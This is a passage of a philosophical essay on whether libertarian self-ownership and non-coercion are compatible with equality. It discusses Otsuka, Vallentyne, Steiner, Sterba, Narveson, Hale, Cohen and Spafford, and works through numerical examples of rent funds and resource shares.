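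For this case, Otsuka proposes taxing only people properly convicted of acts that the state may justifiably treat as crimes. He thinks libertarians could not object to this tax in the way they object to taxes on everyone's income. The non-coercion principle lets us make people pay what they owe for a wrong, but it is less obvious that a burglar owes food to a disabled stranger he never robbed. The tax also raises nothing if nobody commits a crime. So Cohen seems right that people who respect self-ownership can't always guarantee equality. They can still achieve it in some cases, and the island with the popular beach appears to be one.

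### A woman who weaves clothes from her own hair

Otsuka also describes an income that the state can't tax without infringing self-ownership. In the example, a woman's only income is the clothing she weaves from her own hair. If she makes four garments, a 50 per cent tax to help the needy takes two of them. Her materials and tools are parts of her mind and body, so Otsuka concedes that her self-ownership is enough to make the clothes hers.

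Hardly anyone earns a living like this. Otsuka compares her with a farmer who must give half her harvest to hungry orphans or go to prison. If the farmer had bought her land on condition that she give away half the harvest, the state would only be enforcing a contract. Otsuka suggests that people might be able to acquire any land only on condition that they share some of what they grow. The state could then collect half of any farmer's harvest without infringing her self-ownership.

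One farmer signed a contract to share, and the non-coercion principle allows people to enforce it. The other agreed to nothing, so Otsuka has to say that half of the harvest was never fully hers. That may be true, but it needs an argument about how people come to own land.

The weaver example also shows how much the left-libertarian argument depends on natural resources being scarce. Micha Ghertner, commenting on Bertram's post, borrowed the economist Bryan Caplan's example of an economy where physical goods are overabundant and only services are scarce. People who were good at singing or surgery could quickly become richer in services than everyone else, and there would be no valuable land with which to compensate the others. In such an economy, unlike on Otsuka's island, enforcing equality probably would mean forcing people to provide for others.

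### A fund of rents and a tax on benefits

The philosopher Hillel Steiner has defended a simpler left-libertarian scheme, which follows the nineteenth-century American reformer Henry George. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, calls it the equal-share view. People may take land without permission, but anyone who takes more than an equal share by value must compensate the rest. Each holder pays rent into a fund, and everybody receives the same amount from it. The rent is the competitive value of the land in its natural state, roughly what other people would bid for it, so a farmer who drains a marsh doesn't pay extra for the improvement.

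Suppose three people hold land with rents of 90, 30 and 0 a year. The fund receives 120, so each share is 40. The first person pays in 90 and gets back 40, so she pays 50 on balance. The second receives 10 on balance and the third receives 40. If there are n people, R is the total rent and r is the rent on one person's holding, then that person's net receipt is

R/n − r

This gives everyone an equal share of the land's value, but their incomes can still differ greatly. Suppose the first person is a gifted farmer who grows crops worth 210, the second grows crops worth 60, and the third can't farm. After the payments, they have 160, 70 and 40. Vallentyne objects that the equal-share view allows some people to have fabulous lives and others miserable ones, because it does nothing about talents and disabilities that nobody chose.

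Vallentyne's earlier survey, *Left-Libertarian Theories of Justice*, discusses a further tax on whatever people gain from owning land after paying the rent. The first farmer's gain is 210 − 90 = 120 and the second's is 60 − 30 = 30, if we leave aside the effort of farming and assume they could have got nothing from land open to everyone. Vallentyne would allow the state to take up to 100 per cent of these gains. He treats this as a maximum, because officials could hardly measure the gains and people who kept none of them would have no incentive to farm. The actual rate would be whichever raised the most revenue.

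If everyone went on farming as before and shared the fund equally, the three would end up with these amounts:

| Scheme | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 210 | 60 | 0 |
| Rent only | 160 | 70 | 40 |
| Rent and half of the gains | 125 | 80 | 65 |
| Rent and all of the gains | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Equal incomes might still leave the third person worse off, for instance if he needed expensive medicine. Vallentyne would therefore use the fund to make people's opportunities for well-being as equal as possible, instead of dividing it equally. The rent and half of the gains add up to 195. Paying the three people 30, 75 and 90 would bring each to 90. The payments would preserve the incentive to farm only if they depended on people's talents and circumstances, not on how hard they chose to work.

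Even a 100 per cent tax on gains from land would leave some inequality, because it doesn't cover what people could get from land that nobody owned, or services that use no land. Vallentyne imagines someone who gives massages in return for transferable rights to two hours of other people's work. She could accumulate many of these rights and give them to her children, and in principle a rich dynasty could arise that the tax didn't cover. He expects such inequalities to be small in practice.

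Vallentyne considers the tax compatible with full self-ownership because people owe it only if they claim land for themselves. Anyone may live off unowned land without paying. This is a real option while unowned land is plentiful, but it is worth very little in a country where every field has an owner. It is also unclear why a talented person should pay more than her neighbour for an identical plot. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in a footnote to *Left-Libertarianism* (2004), compares charging talented people more to a monopolist charging each customer as much as they will bear. She thinks the practice strains the idea of equal shares of the earth and must come from a broader belief in equality.

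### Two independent assumptions

None of these schemes follows from self-ownership. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka describe self-ownership and egalitarian ownership of the world as "two independent assumptions". They think it is a mistake to derive equality from self-ownership, because self-ownership is also compatible with several unequal ways of owning natural resources. Vallentyne writes that "nothing of substance follows from full self-ownership alone".

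This is slightly exaggerated, as the three themselves note. If space is a natural resource, then full self-ownership prevents anyone from claiming the space that another person can't help occupying. But a rule that I may not buy the ground under your feet is much weaker than a rule that we each get half the island.

Vallentyne gives a good example of why working on a thing doesn't always make it yours. In *Peter Vallentyne’s Response to “Mack on Locke on Property”* (2013), he imagines secretly planting tomatoes on your land. He owns himself and did all the work, but he doesn't own the tomatoes. Similarly, he thinks a self-owner might have to leave whatever she grew on common land to the community, and that full self-ownership is even compatible with natural resources staying in the commons forever. He believes people can acquire land, but he bases this on a separate right to property.

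The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack disagrees. In *Self-ownership, marxism, and egalitarianism*, Mack (2002) argues that self-ownership implies, without further controversial premises, that people may readily become entitled to very unequal holdings. He also argues that a redistributive state must infringe some people's self-ownership. In *Eric Mack’s Response to Peter Vallentyne*, Mack (2013) points out that self-ownership is unequal, since it gives some people rights over much greater talents and energy than others. He expects these people to gather more acorns and cultivate larger fields.

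This seems right as a prediction, but Mack says only that inequality will arise "in all likelihood", which doesn't show that it must arise. Even his bolder claim in the earlier article is weaker than the no-equality conclusion, because people may become entitled to unequal holdings even if fairness sometimes requires equal ones. Adrian, for instance, becomes entitled to more than Bruce, although Otsuka thinks fairness required them to start out equal.

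Much like self-ownership, the non-coercion principle is compatible with both Otsuka's division of the island and Nozick's view that Able may take all of it. Left-libertarians who reach equality from it have added an egalitarian principle about land, and right-libertarians who reach inequality have added a different one. Not everyone accepts that equality needs such an addition. Jesse Spafford, for example, has tried to derive egalitarian conclusions from libertarian premises.

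### Whether the two halves belong together

Even if the two assumptions are compatible, there may be no good reason to hold both. Fried makes two complaints about left-libertarianism, which she repeated a year later in *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005). One is that the idea of self-ownership is too indeterminate to support much. For example, it is unclear whether I interfere with your control over your body if I blow smoke in your face or imitate your voice in an advertisement. Allowing you to stop me reduces my control over my body, and Fried doubts that self-ownership can settle whose control should take priority. She adds that people who believe in self-ownership disagree about whether it permits bequests, voluntary slavery and taxes on earnings.

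Vallentyne and colleagues reply that only part of self-ownership is indeterminate. The more compensation your victims can claim from you, the less secure your own property is, so there is no single strongest set of rights to compensation. But your right to refuse the use of your body doesn't conflict in this way with my right to use mine. Similarly, I don't need anyone's permission to use my own hammer, but I do need your permission if swinging it would hit your car. They admit that self-ownership, taken strictly, has absurd results. A firefighter would violate it if a chip of stone from the fire flew a hundred yards and lightly flicked your hand. They therefore allow exceptions for harms that are trivial, unlikely or unforeseeable, or that avert a catastrophe.

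These exceptions make the view more plausible, but allowing them concedes some of Fried's point, since the idea of self-ownership doesn't determine where to make them. Right-libertarians have the same problem. Zwolinski (2026), in *Freedom, Property, and Self-ownership in Rothbardian Libertarianism*, finds that self-ownership is more complex than Rothbard acknowledges in his arguments for it. The less definite the idea is, the harder it is to prove from it that fairness never requires equality.

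Fried's other complaint is that left-libertarianism is "just liberal egalitarianism in drag". She asks why a just state may give more to untalented people because they lack talent if it may not take more from talented people because they have it. Otsuka answers that this is fair, and Fried replies that people who can appeal to fairness in this way don't need the rest of the theory. She also notes that Steiner later counted the genetic information in living things as a natural resource. On that view, people with valuable genes would owe something to everyone else, and it is hard to see what would remain of their ownership of their talents.

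Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka accept part of the charge, calling some left-libertarians "proud, card-carrying liberal egalitarians". But they think their route to equality has an advantage. A talented worker can plausibly claim a larger share of what she and others produced together, because she contributed more to it, but her claim to a larger share of land that nobody produced is less plausible. This argument won't persuade right-libertarians such as Rothbard and Narveson, who don't think people have to leave a fair share of land for others. The distinction between land and what people produce also gets harder to apply once generations have cleared and drained the land.

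Mathias Risse (2004) makes a deeper criticism in *Does left-libertarianism have coherent foundations?* He argues that the reasons for Otsuka's equal claims to natural resources are in tension with the reasons for his right of self-ownership, so anyone who takes one set of reasons seriously would have to reject the part of the view that the other set supports. For example, if it is unfair for Able to get more land than Infirm by luck, it may seem just as unfair for Able to keep all the benefits of having been born strong.

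Vallentyne and his colleagues hold that a coherent theory can justify its principles in different ways. They think people and natural resources differ in moral status. People can direct their own lives, which is a reason to let them control their bodies. Land has no moral standing and nobody made it, so there is no similar reason to let one person control more of it than another.

This is a reasonable answer, though it doesn't explain why we should correct for bad luck in land but not in talents, or correct for talents only when dividing land. But Risse's objection is about reasons, while an entailment depends on consistency. Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, illustrates the difference with a husband who thinks his wife must be faithful to him but he needn't be faithful to her. Without a good rationale, his position is incoherent, but it isn't strictly inconsistent,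 since both claims could be true. Similarly, if Risse is right, left-libertarianism may be a poor way to support equality, but it could still be a counterexample to the claim that the non-coercion principle rules equality out.

Arneson's own objection is that self-ownership should mean wide freedom to live as one chooses, and that Otsuka's proviso restricts this freedom too harshly. The more able a person is, the less land she may take. The proviso doesn't mention talents, but Arneson thinks it comes too close to discriminating against people for having them. Otsuka can answer, as he did with the inherited acres, that the more able person keeps all her talents and merely receives less land. Whether this answer is enough depends on whether she had a claim to an equal area of land.

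### What raw land is worth

In his 2013 exchange with Peter Vallentyne, Eric Mack raised three difficulties for sharing natural resources equally. It is hard to say what an equally valuable share would be, it isn't obvious why the shares should be equal, and raw nature may hardly benefit us until someone does something with it. In a further reply, *Eric Mack's Reply to Peter Vallentyne 2* (2013), he objected to calling raw stuff "natural resources", giving the example of the ugly, sticky substance that we now call proven oil reserves.

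*Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack* (2013) proposes measuring value by an auction or a suitable market. Vallentyne agrees that the value of land depends on what people can do with it, and says this is why a beautiful seafront costs more than an ugly one. *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson 2* (2013) answers Narveson's view that natural resources as such are worth nothing with an example in which several people need water for their apple trees. All of them would bid something for the rights to a water hole, even though they would still have to carry the water.

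The bids do show that the rights are valuable. Mack could say that oil became valuable only because somebody invented a use for it, and that sharing its value equally takes something from that person. But that person seldom owns the oil field. If the inventor deserves the increase in value, that is a reason to pay the inventor, not a landowner who did nothing.

Vallentyne finds it harder to say why the shares should be equal, and he doesn't claim to prove it. He finds both self-ownership and a limited demand for equality plausible after reflection, admits that most people don't share his view, and adds that every rival proviso needs a justification too. Bertram suggested one that lets people take land as long as everyone else has enough to do and be a range of valuable things. Otsuka objected that this would let one person take 90 per cent of the earth if the other 10 per cent were enough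 for everyone else, which he considers manifestly unfair. Bertram answered that such a large gap would probably leave the others without enough, and Otsuka replied that there must be some cases where it wouldn't.

Someone who sides with Bertram will deny that fairness requires equal shares of the island. But they disagree with those who favour equal shares about whether fairness requires only that everyone has enough, and both sides can accept that no one may be forced to provide for others.

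### How much the able-bodied have left

The writer David Gordon thinks the able-bodied would fare badly. In *Is Inequality Indefensible?* (2003), his review of Otsuka's book in The Mises Review, he asks us to imagine that everyone owns himself, but one person has a legal monopoly of all property beyond what the others need to eke out a living. That person would have almost absolute command, and Gordon thinks it would hardly improve matters if he were the only disabled person in the society. He concludes that Otsuka leaves able-bodied people with an "etiolated" self-ownership and puts them under a dictatorship of the poor and disabled.

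This is an exaggeration on the island with the beach, where the farmers own good land and can play one owner of the seafront off against another. Otsuka says the able-bodied should have a fairly generous portion of resources. But Gordon's objection is stronger when he mentions a blind quadriplegic with a morose disposition. If it takes an enormous amount of wealth to give such a person the same opportunity for welfare as everyone else, the proviso could leave the able-bodied with little more than they need to survive. Steiner's fund avoids this problem because nobody's share depends on how hard they are to please, but for the same reason it does nothing extra for the disabled.

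Gordon recognises that his complaint also applies to people who own no land under ordinary capitalism. He replies that libertarians require people to work on land before they can own it, so one person could hardly acquire all of it. The work requirement limits what the first owners can take, but it does little for someone born after other people have worked on, bought and inherited all the land. Otsuka rejects the requirement as unfair to people who can't work.

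Bertram worried similarly that egalitarians get almost everything from Otsuka's reconciliation and libertarians almost nothing. Otsuka thought a right not to be forced to sacrifice life, limb or labour for others was a significant gain. He conceded that he hadn't reconciled equality with everything else libertarians care about, and he too worried about whether his view left people free enough to favour those close to them. In his book, people may not leave their land to their children, because each generation must find resources as valuable as the last one did.

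The passage of time creates another difficulty for any equal division. Vallentyne imagines two people who divide all natural resources fairly, and two more who pop into existence ten years later. He thinks the division is then unfair and the first two owe the newcomers compensation. To a farmer who has spent those ten years improving her half, this will look very much like having to provide for strangers. Vallentyne answers that she only ever owned the land on condition that others had a fair share of its value, and he notes that Nozick also treats the Lockean proviso as a continuing limit on property. Nozick therefore can't object that her title was conditional, though he can object that the condition is too strict.

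## A starving person who takes from another's surplus

Left-libertarians reach equality by adding an egalitarian rule about land to self-ownership. The American philosopher James Sterba thinks libertarians don't need the extra rule. In his view, their own objection to interference protects a starving person who takes food from someone with plenty, and it eventually leads to equality. Jan Narveson, who thinks a right to liberty leaves no room for a right to equality, has argued with him about this for decades, and *Are Liberty and Equality Compatible?* (2010) presents both their cases at length. Otsuka and Vallentyne hold only that equality is compatible with a ban on forced service, while Sterba makes the stronger claim that a ban on interference supports equality.

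### Ten loaves and two people

Both men start from negative liberty, which is roughly freedom from interference by other people. They agree that each person should have as much of it as everyone else can have too. For the sake of argument, Sterba also accepts the libertarian view that only positive acts count as interference, so merely failing to feed someone doesn't interfere with them.

In *Libertarianism on the Brink*, Sterba (2015) describes the idealised case that they argue about. The rich have more than they need for a decent life, the poor have less, and nobody did anything wrong to get there. For example, suppose Ruth has ten loaves and needs two to get through the week. Paul also needs two but has none, and he has done everything he reasonably can to feed himself. Sterba's argument then goes like this:

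1. Ruth's freedom to use her eight spare loaves without Paul interfering is a negative liberty.
2. Paul's freedom to take two of them without Ruth interfering is also a negative liberty, since it asks only that she not stop him.
3. They can't both have their way over the same two loaves, so a moral rule has to favour one liberty over the other.
4. A moral rule may not require people to do what they can't do, or what it would be unreasonable to ask of them.
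5. It is unreasonable to ask Paul to starve so that Ruth can keep a luxury. It isn't unreasonable to ask Ruth to let two spare loaves go.
6. So the rule should favour Paul's liberty, and Ruth may not stop him.

Step 4 is a strong version of the maxim that "ought" implies "can". The usual version rules out only duties that people are unable to fulfil, so it wouldn't help Paul, who is able to sit still and starve. The libertarian philosopher Roderick Long points out in *Comment on Narveson/Sterba Exchange* (2016) that Sterba's version has no practical consequences until we know which sacrifices are unreasonably great. It seems unreasonable to demand that someone starve rather than steal a loaf of bread, but not that she starve rather than kill and eat her neighbour. We can't derive this difference from an ideal of liberty, because other people might leave her free to do either.

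Sterba also relies on a second principle, that neither side may assume what the other denies. He thinks this requires us to weigh the two liberties by comparing how badly each person would suffer by losing. Most of us would agree that Paul would suffer more. But Long seems right that weighing them this way adds a premise about what matters more, and someone could value negative liberty without accepting that premise.

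At this stage, the right Sterba defends covers only surplus goods, so a woman who produces just enough for her own family may keep all of it, even if her neighbour is hungry through no fault of his own.

### Standing aside and providing

Paul's right only requires Ruth to stand aside while he takes her bread. She doesn't have to bake for him, bring him the bread or tell him where she keeps it. A tax on her earnings would make her hand something over, so Sterba's right may seem easier than a tax to reconcile with the principle that nobody may be forced to provide for others.

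The difference is real for services, because Ruth performs none, but it is much less clear for goods. A burglar who takes a television while its owner sleeps doesn't ask the owner to do anything either, and a government that let people withdraw money from their neighbours' bank accounts would be no less coercive than one that billed the neighbours. If the loaves are fully Ruth's, a rule that makes her let Paul take them forces her to supply goods. If her ownership has an exception for people who would otherwise starve, the rule takes nothing she was entitled to keep from him. So whether Paul's right breaches the non-coercion principle depends mainly on what Ruth owns, not on whether she has to do anything.

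Sterba's list of basic needs includes not only food but also medical care, protection and companionship, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer asks how people can remain free to pursue their own ends if others have a continuing, enforceable claim on their labour, knowledge and emotional involvement. Paul can take a loaf if its owner merely stands aside, but he can have an operation only if a surgeon performs it.

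One of Sterba's own examples raises this difficulty. Talented Tina discovers a cure for cancer and arbitrarily refuses to let Unhealthy Harry have it. Sterba thinks Harry would be justified in using coercion. Harry can simply take the cure if it is a bottle of pills, but if it is a procedure that only Tina can perform, he has to make her perform it, which the non-coercion principle forbids. Sterba concedes that it would be unfair to burden Tina alone, and that productive people should share such burdens. Sharing would lighten Tina's burden, but the others who now have to contribute haven't agreed to do so either.

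Another problem is that some people are too ill to take food themselves. Sterba lets others take it for them, but a right against interference doesn't oblige anyone to do this. The reviewer objects that the sick then get what they have a right to only if somebody volunteers.

Sterba thinks the right to take would lead to a positive right to welfare, which would solve this problem. Some rich people might agree to a right to welfare, since Ruth, for example, might rather pay a tax than have strangers take food from her home. But if she would rather accept that risk, a state that makes her pay requires more of her than not interfering.

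### Who interferes with whom

Narveson thinks Sterba has misdescribed the conflict. *Review of Narveson and Sterba's Are Liberty and Equality Compatible?*, in *Libertarian Papers*, explains that Narveson sees the taking itself as the interference, because taking from people without their consent violates their negative liberty. In *Sterba on Liberty and Welfarism*, Narveson (2015) adds that a duty not to harm people doesn't imply a duty to help them. Sterba can accept this. If Ruth leaves Paul hungry, she has only failed to help him, but if she grabs his arm as he reaches for the bread, she has done something to him.

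According to Sterba, Narveson conceded at a public discussion of their book that, if we set property rights aside, each side can harm the other, but maintained that the poor harm first. Sterba replies that this depends on who acts first. Paul harms Ruth first if he takes two loaves before she has done anything to him, but if she feeds the loaves to her ducks before he has done anything, she harms him first, because he can no longer eat them. Either can also call stopping the other self-defence against a threatened harm. Sterba concludes that we should ask which harm is worse rather than which came first.

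Narveson's better objection is that Sterba talks as though it didn't matter who made the food. If Ruth baked the loaves, it is odd to say she harms Paul by using them, since he would have been just as hungry if she had never baked.

Sterba answers with a story in which Tina makes more sandwiches than she needs and then stops Hungry Harry from eating the extra ones. Harry is no worse off than before she made them, but he is worse off than just after, when he could still have taken one. That alone gives him little ground for complaint. If I open a window to air my room and then close it, a passing burglar is worse off than he was while it was open. To decide which moment to compare Harry's position with, we already need a view about who has a claim to the sandwiches.

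Sterba also insists that his view gives weight to production, since he lets productive people keep enough for a decent life. Long would give production more weight, and he thinks libertarians see these conflicts as between producers and non-producers, either of whom may be rich or poor. He also notes that if the poor have a negative liberty to take from the rich, the rich have a negative liberty to take from the poor, a liberty Sterba doesn't want to defend. Sterba can reply that the poor would lose more, but that again relies on his premise about which losses matter most.

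In a later exchange, Narveson argued that someone who holds on to a thing she took from nobody is acting defensively, while a person who takes it from her is not. Sterba replied that defending a thing is legitimate only if one has a right to it. By this point, they are arguing about property rather than liberty.

### The force behind a property right

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, had made a more general version of Sterba's point in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). In his example, you own a bag of peanuts that I want. The law forbids me to eat the peanuts without your consent, and officials will use force if I persist. You will consent if I pay you five cents, so I am paying to be released from a legal threat.

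Hale thought that the same threat sends people to work. No law orders a man to take a factory job, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to others, and in a settled country it also forbids him to grow food on their land. If he owns nothing, he has to get money from someone who does, usually by doing what an employer tells him. Hale thought that coercion could be justified, and he didn't conclude that property is wrong, but he thought that people who defend the market shouldn't pretend it involves no coercion.

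Cohen later made a similar argument about poverty in a lecture called *Freedom and Money*. He imagined a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Bristol. She is able to board the train, but if she does so without a ticket, somebody will make her get off. Cohen used this example to reject the view that the poor are free to do things but lack the means, as a man with a broken leg is free to run but can't. Unlike that man, the woman is physically able to do what she wants, but other people will interfere unless she pays.

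If Hale and Cohen are right, we can't decide whether Ruth or Paul should have the bread simply by objecting to force, because she needs force to keep it and he may need force to get it. The non-coercion principle is narrower, because it forbids only forcing people to provide for others, and Ruth doesn't force Paul to provide for her just by locking her cupboard. But if every cupboard and field is locked, and the owners will open them only for people who work, the locks are a large part of why Paul works. A supporter of the principle has to explain why this isn't forced service.

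The usual explanation is that force in defence of a right isn't coercion in the relevant sense. A guard who pulls a kidnapper off his victim, for example, doesn't seem to violate the kidnapper's liberty. Nozick relied on the same idea when he called the propertyless worker's choice voluntary. Cohen objected that this implies a justly imprisoned murderer isn't unfree, even though he can't leave his cell. A libertarian can avoid this implication by accepting that prisons and property both limit freedom and arguing that the limits are justified.

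Both versions of the reply depend on Ruth having a right to the bread. That may be easy to show if she grew the wheat on land that nobody else wanted. But we can't show it by saying that Paul would be using force if he took the bread, because whether his taking it counts as wrongful force is what we are trying to settle. We would be arguing in a circle, saying that she may stop him because the bread is hers and that it is hers because he may not take it.

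### Vallentyne's two rules

Vallentyne, in *Equal Negative Liberty and Welfare Rights* (2011), tries to avoid this circularity by defining force without mentioning ownership. He counts interference as forcible only if it is physical interference with someone's body or the threat of it. If you pick an apple and store it for later, and I take it while you are away, it is far from clear that I have forcibly interfered with you. I have spoiled your plan, but a shopper can also do that by buying the last chocolate bar when you were about to buy it. If you own the apple, I have violated your property right, but that is a different complaint from forcible interference.

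On this definition, Paul uses no force if he takes the bread while Ruth is out, but Ruth uses force if she comes home and tackles him. Paul could still be in the wrong, because people may use force to protect what is theirs. So we need to know whether Ruth owns the bread.

Vallentyne compares two rules for claiming unowned land. Under the first, whoever first stakes a claim owns the land fully and may use force to keep everyone else off it. The second is the same, except that people who can't otherwise meet their basic needs may use the land, as long as the owner would still have enough to meet hers. The second rule takes away the owner's freedom to keep these people off the land but gives them the freedom to use it, so neither rule clearly gives people more negative liberty overall.

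Vallentyne concludes that a right to the greatest equal negative liberty is compatible with a right to welfare but doesn't conceptually require it. So Narveson is wrong to think that such a right to liberty comes in only one form, and Sterba's conclusion doesn't follow from liberty alone. Vallentyne doubts that Sterba meant to say it did. He reads Sterba as claiming that the correct moral theory includes a right to welfare because of the strong version of "ought implies can", a principle Vallentyne is sceptical of. Vallentyne would choose the second rule over the first, but he prefers a third, which requires people to leave others an equally valuable share of land, much as left-libertarians propose.

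This verdict seems right, and it also applies to the non-coercion principle. Someone who accepts the first rule will call Paul's meal a theft and someone who accepts the second won't, but both can hold the principle without contradiction.

The first rule has harsh consequences, though. The Notre Dame reviewer imagines shipwrecked people who reach a desert island and grab all the land. Fifty years later another ship sinks, and two survivors swim towards the island. One of them gives birth in the water, so three newcomers arrive at a place where all the land is owned. According to the review, Narveson holds that the newcomers have rights only over their own bodies. The islanders may hire them, help them, offer them slavery in exchange for survival, or push them back into the sea. Narveson expects the islanders to be kind and would call them heartless, but not unjust, if they weren't.

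A libertarian can consistently accept this. But the islanders in the last scenario do more than decline to provide for the baby. They use force to deny it somewhere to be, which is all it has asked of them.

### From enough to equal

Suppose Sterba is right about the bread, and Paul takes two loaves, leaving Ruth with eight. He now has enough, but she has four times as much, so a right to meet basic needs falls far short of a right to equality. Sterba agrees, writing that weighing the liberties of people alive today would not lead to substantial equality, because we could meet all their basic needs and still have resources left for luxuries.

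In the special case where Ruth has only four loaves, Paul's right to take two would leave them with two each. Fairness would then require an equal division, and Paul could carry it out without Ruth having to do anything. One can object that the equality is a coincidence, because it comes from their having the same needs and just enough food. That is a good reason to doubt that Sterba has shown that equality matters in itself, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that fairness never requires equal shares, since that claim was supposed to hold in every case.

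Sterba takes another route to equality, through people who live far away or haven't been born. He argues that they have the same right to welfare as Paul, so we may use no more than we need for a decent life if using more would leave them without enough. To see how this works, imagine that the world contains 1,000 units of a resource that nobody can replace. Each person needs 10 units for a decent life, and each generation has 20 people, who therefore need 200 units between them. If g is the number of generations that will need the resource, the amount left for luxuries is

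1,000 − 200g

With one generation, there are 800 units to spare, and some people may live in luxury. With four generations, there are 200 to spare. With five, there are none, so everyone gets the same share, 10 units.

With a sixth generation, there isn't enough for everyone. Sterba sets such shortages aside as lifeboat cases, which he thinks we should settle only after the simpler conflict between rich and poor. But if humanity has a long future, any fixed stock will eventually run short, even if nobody takes more than they need. His argument supports equality most clearly when the stock is just big enough, and he doesn't claim it always will be. If we learned to make everything cheaply from sand or sunlight, he says, some inequality might be justified. The Notre Dame reviewer complains that he gives very little evidence for his forecast of scarcity.

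The argument also stretches the idea of interference. Ruth can interfere with Paul by grabbing his arm, but we can't do that to someone who will be born in 200 years. Sterba therefore has to say that we interfere with future people by using things up before they are born. If that counts as interference, so does buying the last chocolate bar, and it becomes hard to do anything without interfering with somebody.

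Narveson denies that distant and future people have a right to welfare, and Sterba rejects his reasons in *A Response to Jan Narveson*. The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that we can owe freedom from interference to people who don't exist, since such freedom is meant to be reciprocal. That doubt seems too strong. If I bury a bomb timed to explode in 150 years, I surely wrong the people it kills. But the bomb injures people, while an empty oil well only leaves them without oil they would have liked to find. Many of us think we should leave them some oil anyway. This is easier to explain by saying that they have a fair claim to some of it than by saying that using it all would be using force on them.

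### Spafford's moral tyranny constraint

Jesse Spafford tries to derive equality from a different libertarian complaint, that people shouldn't be free to make others worse off whenever they like. His *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny* (2023) defends social anarchism, which rejects both state authority and private property. He bases it on what he calls the moral tyranny constraint. Under this constraint, a theory of duties is acceptable only if, when everyone fully complies with it, nobody can unilaterally, foreseeably and at their own discretion leave others with less advantage than they would have had if that person had chosen differently.

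"Advantage" means whatever matters in distributive justice, such as welfare. A person acts unilaterally if those who lose by it haven't consented and can't avoid the loss, and discretionarily if she could have done something else without violating a duty. The constraint compares how people would fare if everyone did what the theory tells them to do, not how they actually fare.

Strict equality fails this test. Suppose two people have $10 each and one of them burns $6. Strict equality requires splitting the remaining $14 into $7 each, so the person who burned the money costs the other $3. Under luck egalitarianism, the person who chose the loss bears it and has $4, while the other keeps $10. Spafford concludes that egalitarians should hold people responsible for such choices.

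In a chapter called *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, he uses the constraint to support a demanding version of the Lockean proviso. You may come to own an unowned thing only if your new rights would leave nobody worse off than if you had never existed, again assuming that everyone complied. This must remain true even if you later waive some of those rights and keep others.

Spafford argues that people can easily meet this condition for their own bodies. Suppose Q needs a kidney and P has a healthy one. Without P, her kidney wouldn't exist, so her claim to it leaves Q no worse off than if she had never existed. But suppose P is standing in the only doorway to Q's office, and Q will lose wages if he is late. If P had never existed, Q would have walked straight in, so she can't acquire a right that would stop him from shoving her aside. Spafford's version of self-ownership is therefore weaker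 than the usual kind.

Land and fruit differ from kidneys because they would have existed without P, and Q could have used them. Libertarians often reply that owners improve land or keep others from ruining it, so everybody gains in the end. Spafford answers with an explorer who tries to claim a waterfall. A hiker wants to swim there every morning, not knowing that her sunscreen would make the only drinking water taste of soap forever. A complete ban on swimming would benefit her. But if the explorer owned the waterfall, he could lift the ban for a single morning. The hiker would then have one swim and a lifetime of soapy water, which she would like less than either swimming every day or never swimming. Spafford thinks the explorer can't come to own the waterfall because ownership would give him this power, and that practically every other claim to natural resources fails for the same reason.

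In another chapter, *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements*, Spafford argues that even if nobody owns anything except themselves, people must have some claims to a share of what nobody owns. Otherwise anyone could take whatever they found, and a scavenger could carry off a farmer's whole crop and owe her nothing, which would violate the constraint.

As Spafford says, it doesn't follow that the shares must be equal. A theory that gave one person 100 units of advantage and everyone else 5 would satisfy the constraint just as well, as long as nobody's choices could push the others below 5. To rule this out, he turns to a commitment most libertarians already have, that everyone starts with equal rights. He argues that if people have rights to shares at all, libertarians should make those rights equal too.

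A libertarian could object that equal rights mean the same rules for everyone, such as the same right to claim an unowned field, and that such rules often lead to unequal shares. Spafford replies that rights of this kind let people leave others worse off, so a libertarian who accepts the constraint can't rely on them. That is a reasonable answer to such a libertarian, but the constraint requires much more than the non-coercion principle does. If I open a better bakery across the road from yours, I haven't forced you to provide for anybody, yet on Spafford's view you need some compensation for the customers you lose.

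Both reviewers think the constraint is too strong. Venkatesh's (2024) review in *Mind*, *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny, by Jesse Spafford*, develops an example about haircuts from the philosopher Jason Byas. If Anu wants me to wear my hair long and Bhaskar wants me to crop it, I disappoint one of them whatever I do. Spafford can let me choose, but apparently only if the person I disappoint gets compensation. Long's review in Reason, *A Social Anarchist Issues a Challenge*, makes the same complaint using a man whose beloved marries his rival. Long thinks she is the one living under a tyranny if her right to choose a husband depends on compensating the men she turns down.

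Compensation isn't always possible, either. Venkatesh imagines an official who can afford better care for the elderly or larger tax credits for children, but not both. Whichever she chooses, she leaves some people worse off than they could have been, and she has no money left to compensate them. Spafford can't avoid the problem by letting one person's gain cancel another's loss, because he wants to respect the separateness of persons. He might say that in a fully moral world the people affected would all have agreed to the policy. Venkatesh doubts that getting everyone's agreement is feasible, partly because some of them haven't been born.

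Long's main objection is that libertarians have always treated aggression as much worse than other ways of imposing costs. A cost may count against an action without giving anyone the right to prevent that action by force. He also argues that abolishing private property would make nearly everyone poorer, so the constraint would forbid what it is supposed to require. Spafford can answer this second point because his constraint is about what people owe one another, and he doesn't think that moral facts about ownership change how anyone behaves. But this answer makes his theory less useful as a guide to action. Venkatesh complains that a principle about full compliance gives little guidance to people living among others who don't comply.

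The line between bodies and everything else is also hard to draw. Long asks whether a prosthetic leg is part of its wearer. If it isn't, disabled people own less of what they walk on than everyone else does, but if it is, it is hard to exclude a walking stick, and then other tools. Venkatesh finds Spafford more convincing on land, where Spafford compares owners with governments. A landowner who tells visitors to obey her or leave has much the same power as a state that tells its residents to do so, and libertarians think the state needs the residents' consent. But Venkatesh thinks Spafford moves too quickly from land to things that people make.

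If Spafford is right, a baker doesn't own her loaves, so a hungry man who takes one hasn't made her supply anything of hers. Someone could accept this, and the equal shares that go with it, and still hold that no one may be forced to provide for others. But the principle would then protect only the baker's work. She could respond by baking less or closing the shop, and nobody would be allowed to make her reopen it.

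## A doctor who chooses to work for equal pay

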